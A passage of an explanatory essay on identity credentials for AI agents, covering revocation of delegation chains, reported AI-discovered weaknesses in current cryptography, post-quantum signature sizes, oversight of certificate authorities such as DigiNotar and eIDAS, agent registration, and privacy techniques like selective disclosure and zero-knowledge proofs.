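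Credentials that last for months, such as a finance director's role credential, need explicit revocation. With a status list, the issuer assigns each credential one bit in a long string and changes that bit from 0 to 1 to revoke the credential. A list for a million credentials is 125 kilobytes before compression. A supplier that downloads the list every hour can check any number of credentials against its copy, even while the issuer's server is down, but it may accept a revoked credential for up to an hour.

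An online check of whether a certificate has been revoked gives a current answer, but the server has to handle many queries. Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates to websites, was handling about 340 billion of these queries a month in early 2025. It closed the service that August and now publishes lists of revoked certificates instead.

The checking service can also fail. In June 2025 a faulty policy entry crashed the program that checks whether requests to Google Cloud are authorised, and customers' requests failed around the world. One large region took about two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google said afterwards that it would let requests through when such a check broke down. That is reasonable for a request to read a price list but dangerous for a bank transfer, because a thief might disable the check.

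Short-lived tokens create a similar dependence on the issuer. If the issuer is down for 30 minutes, every agent with a five-minute token has to stop within five minutes. If agents have one-hour tokens and renew them only at expiry, about half will have stopped by the end of the outage. If they renew when half an hour remains, none have to stop. A reader of *From Persistent to Ephemeral*, the essay that proposes new credentials for every task, warned that the service that checks agents before certifying their keys would need 99.9999% availability, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

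A company could use different methods for different risks. For example, an agent could browse prices with a one-hour token but need an online check for any order over €1,000.

### Withdrawing authority from a chain of agents

If the director withdraws her purchasing agent's authority, the sub-agents it started should lose theirs too. This can affect many credentials. If an agent starts three sub-agents, each of those starts three more, and each of those starts another three, the first agent has 39 descendants.

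If the sub-agents carry the whole signed chain, as in Prakash's AIP, the issuer can revoke the director's original grant, and a supplier that checks the status of every link will reject all 39. With OAuth, the authorisation server may have issued each sub-agent a separate token, so it has to keep a record of which tokens came from which and revoke them all. Even without revocation, every sub-agent's authority ends by the time the director's grant expires, because no credential may outlast its parent.

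Revocation is more complicated when an agent works for several people. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats delegations as a network and revokes individual links. An agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of valid delegations leads to it.

Suppose a price-comparison agent gets authority from two sources: the finance director, through her purchasing agent, and the facilities manager. If the director revokes her purchasing agent's authority, the price-comparison agent can still work for the facilities manager. If he also revokes his grant, it loses access. But if his own authority came from the director's grant, the two sources would not be independent, and revoking that grant would end both.

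The remaining path should also determine what the agent may do. If the director had allowed orders up to €5,000 and the facilities manager only €500, the limit should fall to €500 when the director withdraws her approval. If an attacker has taken over the price-comparison agent, the firm should revoke the agent's own key, which removes both paths and cuts the agent off from everyone.

Revocation cannot undo what an agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent may keep running after its parent changes plans, and that a saved result may remain after the agent loses access to the source. Revoking Drift's tokens stopped further copying but did not recover the records already copied.

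### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

Revocation assumes that the signature scheme itself is sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so patching one company's software will not remove them. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms meant to withstand quantum computers.

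On 2 December the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and two other US bodies said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to it. The technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the discovery was new and valid, but would not name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

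Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither OpenAI, Anthropic nor the US government has revealed which standards are affected, or whether the discovery breaks or only weakens them. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and wants to see the results of any future work first.

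In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers from the NSA's advice that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. These include P-256, which most passkeys use, and the curve behind Ed25519, a fast signature scheme common in agent protocols. Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, points out that the NSA tells operators to look for these curves in their systems but still accepts RSA and a larger curve, P-384, as temporary measures.

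The NSA's list is weak evidence of a new attack. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, argues that the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA, so it would probably have made the same choices anyway. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, makes a similar point about Ed25519, noting that the NSA typically recommends only one algorithm of each broad type.

Other reports conflict about which algorithms are affected. Soghoian reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, whose company was briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are. Bruce Schneier, a well-known cryptographer, heard from a source he trusts that P-256 was broken, though he noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported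 that the findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA. A company choosing an algorithm for new credentials can sensibly avoid 256-bit curves without knowing which account is right.

### What forged signatures would do

Someone who steals the manager's key can sign only as that manager, but someone who could work out private keys from public ones could sign as anyone who used the scheme, and none of the owners would find anything missing.

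An issuer's key would be the most valuable target. With it, an attacker could sign a credential for a finance director who does not exist and then create a delegation credential for her agent. Status lists would help little, because they cover only the credentials that the issuer knows about. If the issuer signed the list with the broken scheme, the attacker could forge the list too. Hurst adds that an attacker could impersonate a website or sign a malicious software update.

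Issuing new keys would not be enough. Hurst explains that any device that still trusts an old root key would accept certificates forged under it, even if the device also trusted the replacement. So the old key has to be removed from every device, and some may be difficult to update.

Weakened algorithms also put old records at risk. A login signature has to be secure only when the bank checks it, because the next login uses a new number, but a signature on a ten-year lease has to remain convincing for at least ten years. If Ed25519 became forgeable in 2030, anyone could then produce a lease dated 2026 with a signature that verifies as the landlord's. The genuine lease would still verify too, so the landlord could deny signing either one.

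Parties can prevent this by proving that a record existed before anyone could forge its signature. For example, a timestamping service could sign the lease's digest and the date with a post-quantum algorithm, or the parties could publish the digest where nobody can later alter it. A lease forged in 2030 could not have a timestamp from 2026. But this works only for records dated this way before forgery becomes possible. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, and somebody else may have found the same weaknesses earlier, so it is hard to know the cutoff for the affected algorithms.

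### The size of post-quantum signatures

The main replacement for today's signatures is ML-DSA, which NIST standardised in 2024 and which takes up much more space. The table compares chains of four delegations under Ed25519 and ML-DSA, using the sizes in their standards. Such a chain could run from a firm to its director, her agent, a sub-agent and a second sub-agent.

| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA-87 |
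|---|---|---|---|
| One signature | 64 bytes | 3,309 bytes | 4,627 bytes |
| Four signatures | 256 bytes | 13,236 bytes | 18,508 bytes |
| One public key | 32 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 2,592 bytes |
| Four signatures and four public keys | 384 bytes | 21,044 bytes | 28,876 bytes |

ML-DSA-65 makes the signatures in the chain about 52 times as large. The NSA requires ML-DSA-87, which has even larger signatures, for the most sensitive government systems.

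Agents often send tokens in the header of a web request, and many servers reject a header line longer than about 8 kilobytes. The four signatures take up 13 kilobytes, so an agent would have to send the chain in the body of the request instead, or send it once and refer to it by its digest afterwards. At 10,000 requests a second, sending the signatures every time would take 132 megabytes a second, compared with 2.6 under Ed25519.

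HAWK, a candidate for a later US standard, had much smaller signatures, at 555 bytes each on its lowest security setting, or 2,220 bytes for four. It had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic published an attack on it in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* on 28 July 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found a way to effectively halve HAWK's key strength. This took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

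Halving the bit strength of a 128-bit scheme would cut an attack from about 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁶⁴, which is 18 billion billion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no credentials needed replacing.

ML-DSA, like HAWK, relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack on HAWK does not work against ML-DSA, but AI models are also finding results about lattices in general. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic published one such result on 30 November, saying it had no practical consequences but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". NIST (2026) assessed Anthropic's reported results and remains confident in its post-quantum standards. Schneier (2026), in *NSA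 Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was nevertheless surprised by the NSA's urgency, because the new algorithms are all relatively young.

### Being able to change algorithms

Replacement algorithms may also have weaknesses, so institutions need to be able to change algorithms more than once. Engineers call this ability cryptographic agility. At a minimum, each credential has to identify its algorithm, and each relying party needs a list of accepted algorithms that it can update without rebuilding its software.

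A supplier that accepts either old or new signatures is only as safe as the weaker kind, because an attacker can choose which to forge. It could instead require both an Ed25519 signature and an ML-DSA-65 signature on every link, so that an attacker would have to forge both. The Ed25519 signatures would add only 256 bytes to the four-link chain's 13,236, or about 2%. Valsorda already recommends keys that combine the two schemes for logging in to servers.

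Hardware is harder to change. Many security keys cannot take on a new algorithm after they leave the factory, so a firm that gave one to every employee may have to enrol everyone again. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors before purchase how a device would change the algorithm it uses to check its own software. They can then choose another product if the change would require replacing the circuit board.

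Officials set their deadlines expecting a slower move. An executive order in June 2026 gave US agencies until 2031 to change the signatures on their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish the rest. According to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*, NIST's October timetable deprecated RSA and elliptic curves after 2030. NIST now plans a faster timetable, and Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems by mid-2027.

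Governments have missed such deadlines before. Hurst recalls that US agencies had until December 2009 to start signing the records that translate their web addresses into network addresses. Nearly 17 years later, NIST's scans still find unsigned federal domains.

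## Who issues credentials and who oversees the issuers

Better algorithms do not protect a supplier from an issuer that signs a false credential. Suppose a credential names a purchasing agent and the firm it buys for. The supplier's software can confirm who signed it, but the supplier still has to judge whether that issuer checks firms properly and whether anyone would stop it if it did not. Every chain of signatures ends at keys that the software trusts from the start, so the supplier also depends heavily on whoever chooses those keys.

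Browser makers have dealt with the problem of overseeing issuers since the 1990s. Every secure website has a certificate from a certification authority, and a few companies decide which authorities their browsers accept.

### How browser makers choose authorities

A browser relies on a root store, a list of the top-level keys of accepted authorities. When a customer opens her bank's site, the browser follows the signatures from the bank's certificate up to a key on the list, and shows a warning if it can't reach one. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft each maintain a list. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets these conditions, among others:

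- **Entry.** The authority needs a root key less than five years old, an outside auditor's evidence that it generated the key properly, and at least one complete audit.
- **Audits.** An auditor must repeat the complete audit at least once a year, leaving no period uncovered.
- **Incidents.** The authority must report its failures on a public website, however harmless they seem.
- **Sale.** The authority must normally give Google 30 days' notice of a sale, and the buyer does not automatically inherit its place.

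Google can remove a certification authority from Chrome's trusted list at its "sole discretion" if it judges that the risk to Chrome's users exceeds the benefit. It has less freedom over the basic rules for issuing certificates, which authorities and browser makers set together in an industry forum. Google also runs a certification authority, so it decides whether Chrome trusts its competitors.

Any authority on the list can issue a certificate for almost any website, so one careless member endangers everyone. If each of 100 authorities had an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one a year would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

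### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that issued certificates for websites, government services and legally binding signatures. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed what happened when an intruder got into its network in 2011:

- **17 June.** The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers and worked inwards from there.
- **10 July.** The intruder issued the first false certificates.
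- **19 July.** DigiNotar repaired a routine check that had stopped working, and it revealed certificates that were missing from the company's records. Staff revoked the ones they found, and by the end of the month they thought the incident was over.
- **August.** Attackers used a false certificate for Google's sites, which DigiNotar had missed, to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses. Some 95% were in Iran.
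- **28 August.** A Gmail user posted a warning from his browser on a Google support forum, and the break-in became public.

The public learnt of the false certificates 49 days after the intruder made the first one, and 40 days after DigiNotar discovered them. An ordinary certificate check could not expose them, because DigiNotar's signature on them was genuine. The Gmail user got a warning only because Chrome runs an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A small bank named on a false certificate would not have had that protection.

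Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar kept its logs on the same servers that the intruder controlled. Official accreditation had not ensured that DigiNotar took basic precautions. SC Magazine's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge* reports that DigiNotar's most critical servers had easily guessed passwords and undetected malware.

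The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most of the remaining browser makers followed. The telecoms regulator ended the company's registration for qualified signatures on 14 September, and a court declared it bankrupt on 20 September. But DigiNotar's government certificates were not revoked until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some of its other certificates for longer, with extra safeguards. An issuer that many public services depend on is hard to remove quickly, even when everyone agrees that it has failed.

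### Certificate Transparency

The DigiNotar break-in prompted a system of public logs called Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe its aim as letting anyone audit the authorities, and the logs as well. In today's browsers it works as follows:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft of it to public logs run by several organisations.
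2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which the authority usually puts in the certificate.
3. The browser rejects a certificate that does not come with timestamps from at least two logs.
4. The owner of a domain, or a monitoring service, searches the logs for certificates in its name and raises the alarm about any it did not request.

A dishonest operator might delete an entry from a log or show different lists to different people. The log combines the digests of its entries in pairs, and keeps combining the results until one digest represents the whole log. Observers can detect either kind of tampering by comparing final digests. Proving that one certificate is in a log of a billion takes about 30 digests, or 1 kilobyte, because 2³⁰ is just over a billion.

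If this system had existed in July 2011, DigiNotar's false Google certificate would either have appeared in a public log or failed in the browser. But logging exposes a false certificate only if somebody checks the logs. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. One remained valid for more than three months. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing. It had logged them, but Cloudflare, which runs logs and sells a service that monitors them, did not notice until outsiders reported the certificates in September 2025. Its monitoring had not covered certificates for numerical addresses and had produced too many alerts for staff to read.

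A similar log could help firms find false credentials for agents. The finance director's firm could search it for agents that claim to work for the firm without its authorisation. Few firms would want to publish what each agent may buy and from whom, so the log would need to leave that out. It could list only which issuer had certified which firm's key, since a thief needs a false entry there before he can sign false delegations.

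### Removing an authority without breaking websites

Browser makers now remove certificate authorities for poor conduct, without waiting for a disaster. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced the removal of Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, citing repeated compliance failures and unkept promises to improve. Google gave two months' notice. Chrome continued to accept their certificates issued by 31 July 2025 until those expired, but rejected newer ones by default. Companies could still trust either authority on their own computers.

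This gradual method depends on Certificate Transparency logs, because Chrome judges a certificate's age by their timestamps. An authority therefore can't keep issuing trusted certificates by backdating them. In 2016 Mozilla found that WoSign, a Chinese authority, had backdated certificates to get round an earlier deadline.

Large authorities have to follow the same rules. DigiCert told customers in *Google Chrome Root Removal* (2026) that Chrome would drop three DigiCert roots on 1 July because it now accepts only roots used solely for websites. The Spanish authority Firmaprofesional broke that rule with seven certificates. In its public incident report, hosted by Mozilla (2026), Firmaprofesional accepts a cut-off of 30 September and says it will ask browser makers to remove the root.

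The same rule means agents' issuers will need a separate system of oversight. From March 2027, new certificates under Chrome's roots may serve only to prove a website's identity to its visitors. An agent that must prove its identity to a website will need a certificate from outside those roots. Web Bot Auth still gets some protection from website certificates, because a site fetches the operator's keys over a secure connection, but the certificate confirms only the operator's domain.

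A certificate authority can lose browser makers' trust and still issue credentials for agents. Cloudflare reported that Chrome and Mozilla would stop accepting new website certificates from Entrust after November 2024 because of compliance concerns. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture* now promotes a unique cryptographic identity for every agent, tied to a human owner. The browser makers' complaints were about website certificates and do not show that Entrust's agent identities are unsafe. But Chrome's requirements for yearly audits and public incident reports do not cover those identities.

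### Public supervision in the EU

Fina was not on Google's, Apple's or Mozilla's lists, but Microsoft accepted it and it was on an EU trusted list. EU trusted lists come from eIDAS, the European Union's law on electronic identification and trust services (*Regulation (EU) No 910/2014*, 2014). Under eIDAS, governments oversee issuers directly.

A company that wants to issue qualified signatures hires an accredited assessor and sends the assessor's report to a national supervisory body, along with a plan for winding down the service. If the body approves, the country adds the company to its trusted list, which software can read. The company must pay for a new audit at least every two years, and the supervisory body can withdraw the company's qualified status.

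eIDAS also deals with who pays for mistakes. Better Regulation's *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof* (2024) gives the current text, under which anyone harmed by a provider's breach of the rules can seek compensation. Ordinarily the victim has to prove that the provider was careless or acted on purpose. For a qualified provider the burden is reversed, as the version in British law, *Article 13 Liability and burden of proof*, also sets out, and the provider has to prove that it was not at fault. So if a qualified issuer gave a thief a signature in the finance director's name, her firm would not have to find out what had gone wrong inside the issuer's office. The provider can limit its exposure by telling customers in advance what its certificates are suitable for.

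Governments and browser makers have fought over whose list of trusted issuers browsers should follow. The draft of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1183* (2024), which amended eIDAS, required browsers to recognise qualified website certificates. Mozilla and hundreds of security researchers objected that a government could then force browsers to accept an authority they considered unsafe. Supporters replied that four American companies should not decide which European issuers count. The final law keeps the requirement but lets a browser maker act against particular certificates if it has well-founded security concerns. The browser maker must then notify the supervisory body, which investigates and can ask the browser maker to stop. This gives issuers a route of appeal that Chrome's policy does not offer.

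None of this supervision is designed for agents. eIDAS provides signatures for people and seals for organisations, so an agent's credential would have to derive its authority from a person's signature or an organisation's seal.

### Candidates for issuing agents' credentials

Few organisations issue credentials for agents yet, so the table compares how the main candidates run the nearest schemes they have.

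| Issuer | Who admits it | Who audits it | Who can remove it | Who pays for mistakes | Where an agent's owner can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government, or a provider it supervises | Supervisory body | Accredited assessor | Supervisory body | A qualified EU provider, unless it proves it was not at fault | Regulator or courts |
| AI company | Nobody; it publishes its own keys | Auditors it chooses, if any | Each shop or site, for itself | Often the customer, above a cap in the terms of service | The company |
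| Cloud or web-infrastructure firm | Customers that adopt its service | Mostly auditors it chooses | Customers that leave | Often the customer, under the contract | The firm; a site can usually override its choice |
| Card network | Banks and shops that join | The network, with some oversight by financial regulators | Banks and shops that leave | Banks, shops or cardholders, under dispute rules and law | The network, through the agent's developer |
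| Business registry such as GLEIF | GLEIF, for vLEI issuers | GLEIF | GLEIF | Depends on contracts and national law | The issuer, then GLEIF |
| Employer | Nobody, for its own agents | Its own auditors | Trading partners, by refusing its key | Usually the employer | Management |
| Decentralised scheme | Nobody | Anyone who inspects the ledger | Nobody; others can only ignore an identifier | Usually whoever relied on it | Nobody |

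An employer has the best reason to be careful about what it signs. If the director's firm gives its agent a credential for €50,000 instead of €5,000, the firm will probably have to honour the orders. By contrast, an AI company that certifies its own agent as safe gains customers from the claim, while someone else bears most of the loss if the claim is wrong. But even with a careful employer, a supplier that doesn't know the firm has no reason to accept a key just because the firm says the key belongs to it.

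A business registry can help establish which firm an agent acts for. GLEIF, overseen by a committee of public authorities, could vouch for the issuer that identified the firm, and the firm could then sign its agent's delegation credential. *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) lists GLEIF among the bodies building ways to verify agents. A private shopper could prove her identity with a government wallet and sign the delegation herself. In either case, the AI company would only need to state which software is running. Each issuer would then sign only what it can know, and a mistake by the AI company would not give anyone power to spend the firm's money.

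No company can cancel a decentralised identifier. This protects the owner of an unpopular agent, but it also protects a fraudster.

The ability to switch issuers may matter more to an agent's owner than a formal right of appeal. Website owners had no say when Chrome rejected Entrust, but they could get a certificate from dozens of other authorities. The director has the same freedom only if shops accept credentials from several issuers. If every shop relied on one card network's directory, a mistaken removal would stop her agent from buying anything until the network corrected it. However, accepting more issuers also gives thieves more targets.

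### What American agencies have done

In its February 2026 concept paper, NIST proposed a demonstration project to show companies how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project is meant to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. It would begin with agents inside an organisation, such as those that manage calendars, handle security alerts or deploy software, because the organisation can control both the agents and the systems they use. Agents from untrusted outside sources would come later, so the project would not at first address the supplier's problem of deciding whether to trust a stranger's agent.

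The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session. NIST was still planning the project at that point. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* acknowledged that agents acting for consumers are harder to deal with, because a shop has little control over how a visitor's agent identifies itself. The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST says that work is in its early phases.

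NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, which began in February 2026, has three parts: voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, support for open protocols, and research into agent security and identity. It does not license, audit or remove issuers. Companies can adopt such guidelines quickly and drop them when they prove wrong, but the guidelines give no new remedy to a supplier harmed by a careless issuer.

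Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence agencies, said at a defence conference in August 2026 that AI agents need a common identity system and that the agencies do not yet have one. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) describes the requirement as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and agents, though the phrase appears to be the reporter's. Security policy used to give each user as little access as possible, and Cossa is concerned that agencies now give an agent everything it needs to work alone. His office planned to begin testing identity tools that autumn.

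A birth certificate is only a partial analogy, since an agent can be copied and its model replaced. The certificate could record who created the agent and who is responsible for it, but the agent's permissions would need separate credentials that expire. A certificate requirement is easier to enforce inside government than on the open web, because agencies can refuse to run any agent that lacks one.

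### Registering every agent or only some

People who favour registering every agent want a person to be responsible for each one. A developer who commented on NIST's August post argued for licensing agents the way governments license cars. Enterprise Security Tech reports that guidance from government cyber agencies recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges. It also quotes Surace, a security executive, who says each agent should have a human owner. In *Cybersecurity, Better Identity Coalitions Submit Comments to NIST on Agentic AI*, Kotz reports that two industry coalitions asked that organisations be able to reconstruct an agent's failure and assign responsibility for it. The guidance and the coalitions' request concern accountability, and neither requires a public register.

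Universal registration also means that no one has to decide in advance which agents are dangerous. An agent that compares prices today may get a payment tool tomorrow, and even one that only reads pages can overload a shop's website.

The main objections to a register are its scale and the difficulty of enforcing it. If a million firms each started 1,000 short-lived sub-agents a day, the register would need a billion new entries daily. Let's Encrypt, the largest issuer of website certificates, issued about 10 million a day in late 2025. Anyone can also run an agent on a home computer with a freely available model, and criminals would not register theirs. Police can stop a car without a number plate, but a website could not block every unregistered visitor without also blocking most people.

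Registration for high-stakes acts is easier to enforce because a bank or shop is already involved where the harm would occur. For example, a bank could refuse any transfer above €1,000 from an agent without a registered owner. Chan and colleagues come closest to this position in arguing for identifying agents that make financial transactions or contact people. A threshold gives agents a reason to split large transfers into small ones, so the bank would have to add them up. The threshold would also miss harm that consists of many trivial acts, such as a million unwanted messages. Registering the operators of large services, and leaving them to track their own copies, would cover much of that gap with far fewer entries.

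### Infrastructure firms as gatekeepers

Even without a law on registration, a private company can use its own list to decide which agents get to use much of the web. In August 2025 Cloudflare, which serves about a fifth of all websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its software as an ordinary browser to read sites that had blocked it. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic. Perplexity replied that its assistant fetches pages when a user asks a question, much as a browser does, and that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic.

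Cloudflare's defenders can point out that the websites are its customers. A shop owner who has refused a visitor is entitled to have the refusal enforced, and few shops could detect a disguised agent without help. With a shared list, thousands of sites also benefit when one discovers an abusive agent.

Critics object that Cloudflare, a private company, is deciding who may use a public resource. If it does not recognise a start-up, the start-up's agent may be blocked from sites whose owners have never heard of it, because many owners keep the default settings. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it has offered sites a way to charge AI crawlers for access.

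This power comes from the list and the defaults rather than from signatures, since any site can check a Web Bot Auth signature and decide for itself without consulting Cloudflare. The list and the defaults therefore need rules. An infrastructure firm could publish its criteria, give notice before removing an agent that poses no immediate danger, let every site override its decision, and send disputes to an outside reviewer. An agent's owner who is blocked without notice can lose access to thousands of shops in a day, whereas Google gave the customers of Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock two months to find another issuer.

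### Specifications written by vendors

Companies that sell identity products also write many of the rules for agents' credentials. Vouched, which sells identity checks, wrote a specification for identifying agents and donated it to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body, in March 2026. The foundation renamed it the Know Your Agent Operating System (KYA-OS), although it is a set of rules for credentials, not an operating system.

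The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of compliance. At the first, a company can start with the login identifiers it already has. The second requires decentralised identifiers, signed delegation credentials and support for revocation. The third also requires the company to manage credentials throughout their life and keep audit records that nobody can alter. Two firms that both comply with KYA-OS may therefore offer a supplier very different levels of assurance.

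Vendors' drafts have advantages. Vouched has already built and demonstrated a system that lets a shop verify the agent, the buyer and the buyer's permission. A committee starting from nothing might take years. The foundation says a task force of several organisations is now refining the specification and building prototypes, so it no longer belongs to one company. OAuth also began with engineers at a few web companies before the IETF took it over.

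A company that donates a standard can still have an advantage, because it already has a working product and its engineers know the text best. The foundation's announcement linked the standard's new name to a page on Vouched's website. The foundation also has a stake in the design. Its executive director said it was widely understood that centralised identity fails when agents from different organisations deal with one another. Prakash disputes this, and NIST favours extending OAuth and SPIFFE.

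Commercial influence is common in this field. *Reflections on AGNTCon + MCPCon Europe 2026* (Caballero, 2026), written by someone who works for the foundation, describes a large conference on agent standards where sponsors supplied most of the main-stage talks and many speakers promoted their own products. Caballero still found the talks varied and several useful. Who wrote KYA-OS is a weaker test of it than whether a competitor can build a compatible product without Vouched's permission, and whether the task force adopts changes that Vouched opposes.

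### Credentials from other countries

An agent can order from a foreign supplier as easily as from a local one, but its principal's credential may have no legal force in the supplier's country. The EU aims to prevent this among its member states. A recital in eid.as' *eIDAS Regulation* says businesses should be able to rely on digital identities recognised across the Union, whichever member state provides them. A Portuguese supplier could then accept a German director's wallet without studying German procedures.

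EU recognition of issuers from outside the bloc requires a decision by the Commission or an international agreement. Britain kept a version of eIDAS when it left and still accepts EU qualified signatures, but the EU does not give British signatures the same status. The original contents list in Gibraltar Laws' copy of eIDAS, *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), includes articles on mutual recognition and on issuers from other countries. Gibraltar Laws marks both as deleted in the January 2021 version, although the keys and the mathematics had not changed. The articles on liability and supervision remain.

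When many countries recognize each other's credentials, firms don't have to enroll again in each country where they trade. But a supplier then depends on the most careless regulator in the group, and on governments that might order an issuer to certify a false identity. Most of DigiNotar's victims lived in Iran and had no say in how the Netherlands supervised it. A supplier can limit the risk by accepting foreign credentials for small orders and asking for a second, independent credential for large ones.

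Website certificates work almost everywhere without a treaty because people around the world use the same few browsers. But the arrangement has political limits. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions stopped some Russian sites from renewing certificates with foreign authorities. Russia set up a state authority to issue certificates instead, and the major Western browsers did not add it to their lists of trusted authorities. Russians who wanted to use those sites without warnings had to install the state's root certificate or switch to a Russian browser.

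## Privacy and exclusion

Signed requests help a shop trust an agent, but they also make it easier for others to learn about the person who sent it. In December 2026 Flanagan argued that an agent's dealings can disclose a person's aims, her constraints and the decisions she is willing to delegate, as well as her actions. Ordinary browsing might show that someone visited several airlines' websites, while an agent's requests might show that she wanted a flight under a certain price that suited a medical condition, and that she was travelling to a job interview she wanted to keep secret from her employer.

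No company in that transaction needs all of those facts, but someone who collected the requests could combine the facts. Some tools for holding agents to account add to this risk. Hardt's missions, for example, record a person's purpose in prose.

### How two services can link one person

Suppose the finance director's personal agent signs all its requests with the same key. It orders her heart medicine from an online pharmacy, which needs her name and address. Later it searches a recruitment site for finance jobs in Lisbon without giving her name. Both sites record the agent's public key. If they sell their records to the same data broker, the broker can use the key to link the job search to her name and heart condition.

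If the agent's operator used one key for 100,000 customers, the match would show only that both requests came from the same product.

Services may be able to link a person's records even if they never learn her name. World, co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, scans people's irises to confirm that each is a distinct human. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes a test version of a toolkit that lets people delegate their World ID to agents. AgentLair (2026), an email service for agents, looks up an agent's cryptocurrency wallet in World's registry and receives an anonymous ID for the human behind it. Two services that see the same wallet could match their records. If the registry gives every service the same ID for a person, they could match her records even if she used a different wallet with each.

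### Hiding the links

An agent could use a different identifier for each service, as passkeys already do. It could compute each identifier by hashing one secret together with the service's name. A pharmacy would then recognise the agent on its next visit, but a recruitment site would see an unrelated identifier. If a login provider assigns the identifiers instead, it knows which ones belong together, so the provider and a service can identify the agent's user by pooling their records.

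**Selective disclosure.** The EU wallet lets its holder reveal that she is over 18 while a digest hides her birth date. Flanagan co-chairs an IETF group that has sent a compact version of this technique to the IETF's steering group. But Flanagan (2026) warns in *SPICE* that selective disclosure does not by itself prevent presentations from being linked. If a holder shows the same credential to two shops, both see the same signature from the issuer and can match it. An issuer can prevent this by supplying, say, 50 copies with different keys and random numbers, and the wallet then uses each copy once. An issuer that keeps a record of the copies could still tell either shop whose copy it received.

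**Zero-knowledge proofs.** These prove that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For example, the director can prove that she knows a secret number, 7, when the shop knows only that 2 raised to that number leaves a remainder of 13 on division by 23:

1. She picks a random number, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The shop sends a random challenge, 3.
3. She calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and sends the remainder on division by 11, which is 3. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps when only their remainders on division by 23 matter.)
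4. The shop calculates 2³ = 8 and 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves a remainder of 8 on division by 23. The two match, so it accepts.

The random 4 hides the 7 in her answer. The shop learns nothing about the secret from the exchange, because it could have made up an equally valid set of numbers by choosing the challenge and the answer first and working backwards. Someone who doesn't know the secret can cheat only by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is 1 in 11 here and negligible with the larger numbers that real systems use.

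A wallet can use the same idea to prove that it holds an issuer's signature on a birth date at least 18 years ago, without showing the date or the signature. Fresh random numbers make each proof look unrelated to the last. If a service needs to recognise returning customers, the wallet can add a pseudonym computed from the service's name and a secret in the credential, and prove that it computed the pseudonym correctly. The issuer can sign that secret without seeing it, so the issuer cannot work out the pseudonyms.

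| Method | Hidden from the relying party | Hidden from the issuer | Hidden if they pool records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identifiers from a login provider | Her identifiers elsewhere | Usually nothing about where she logs in | Nothing about which accounts are hers |
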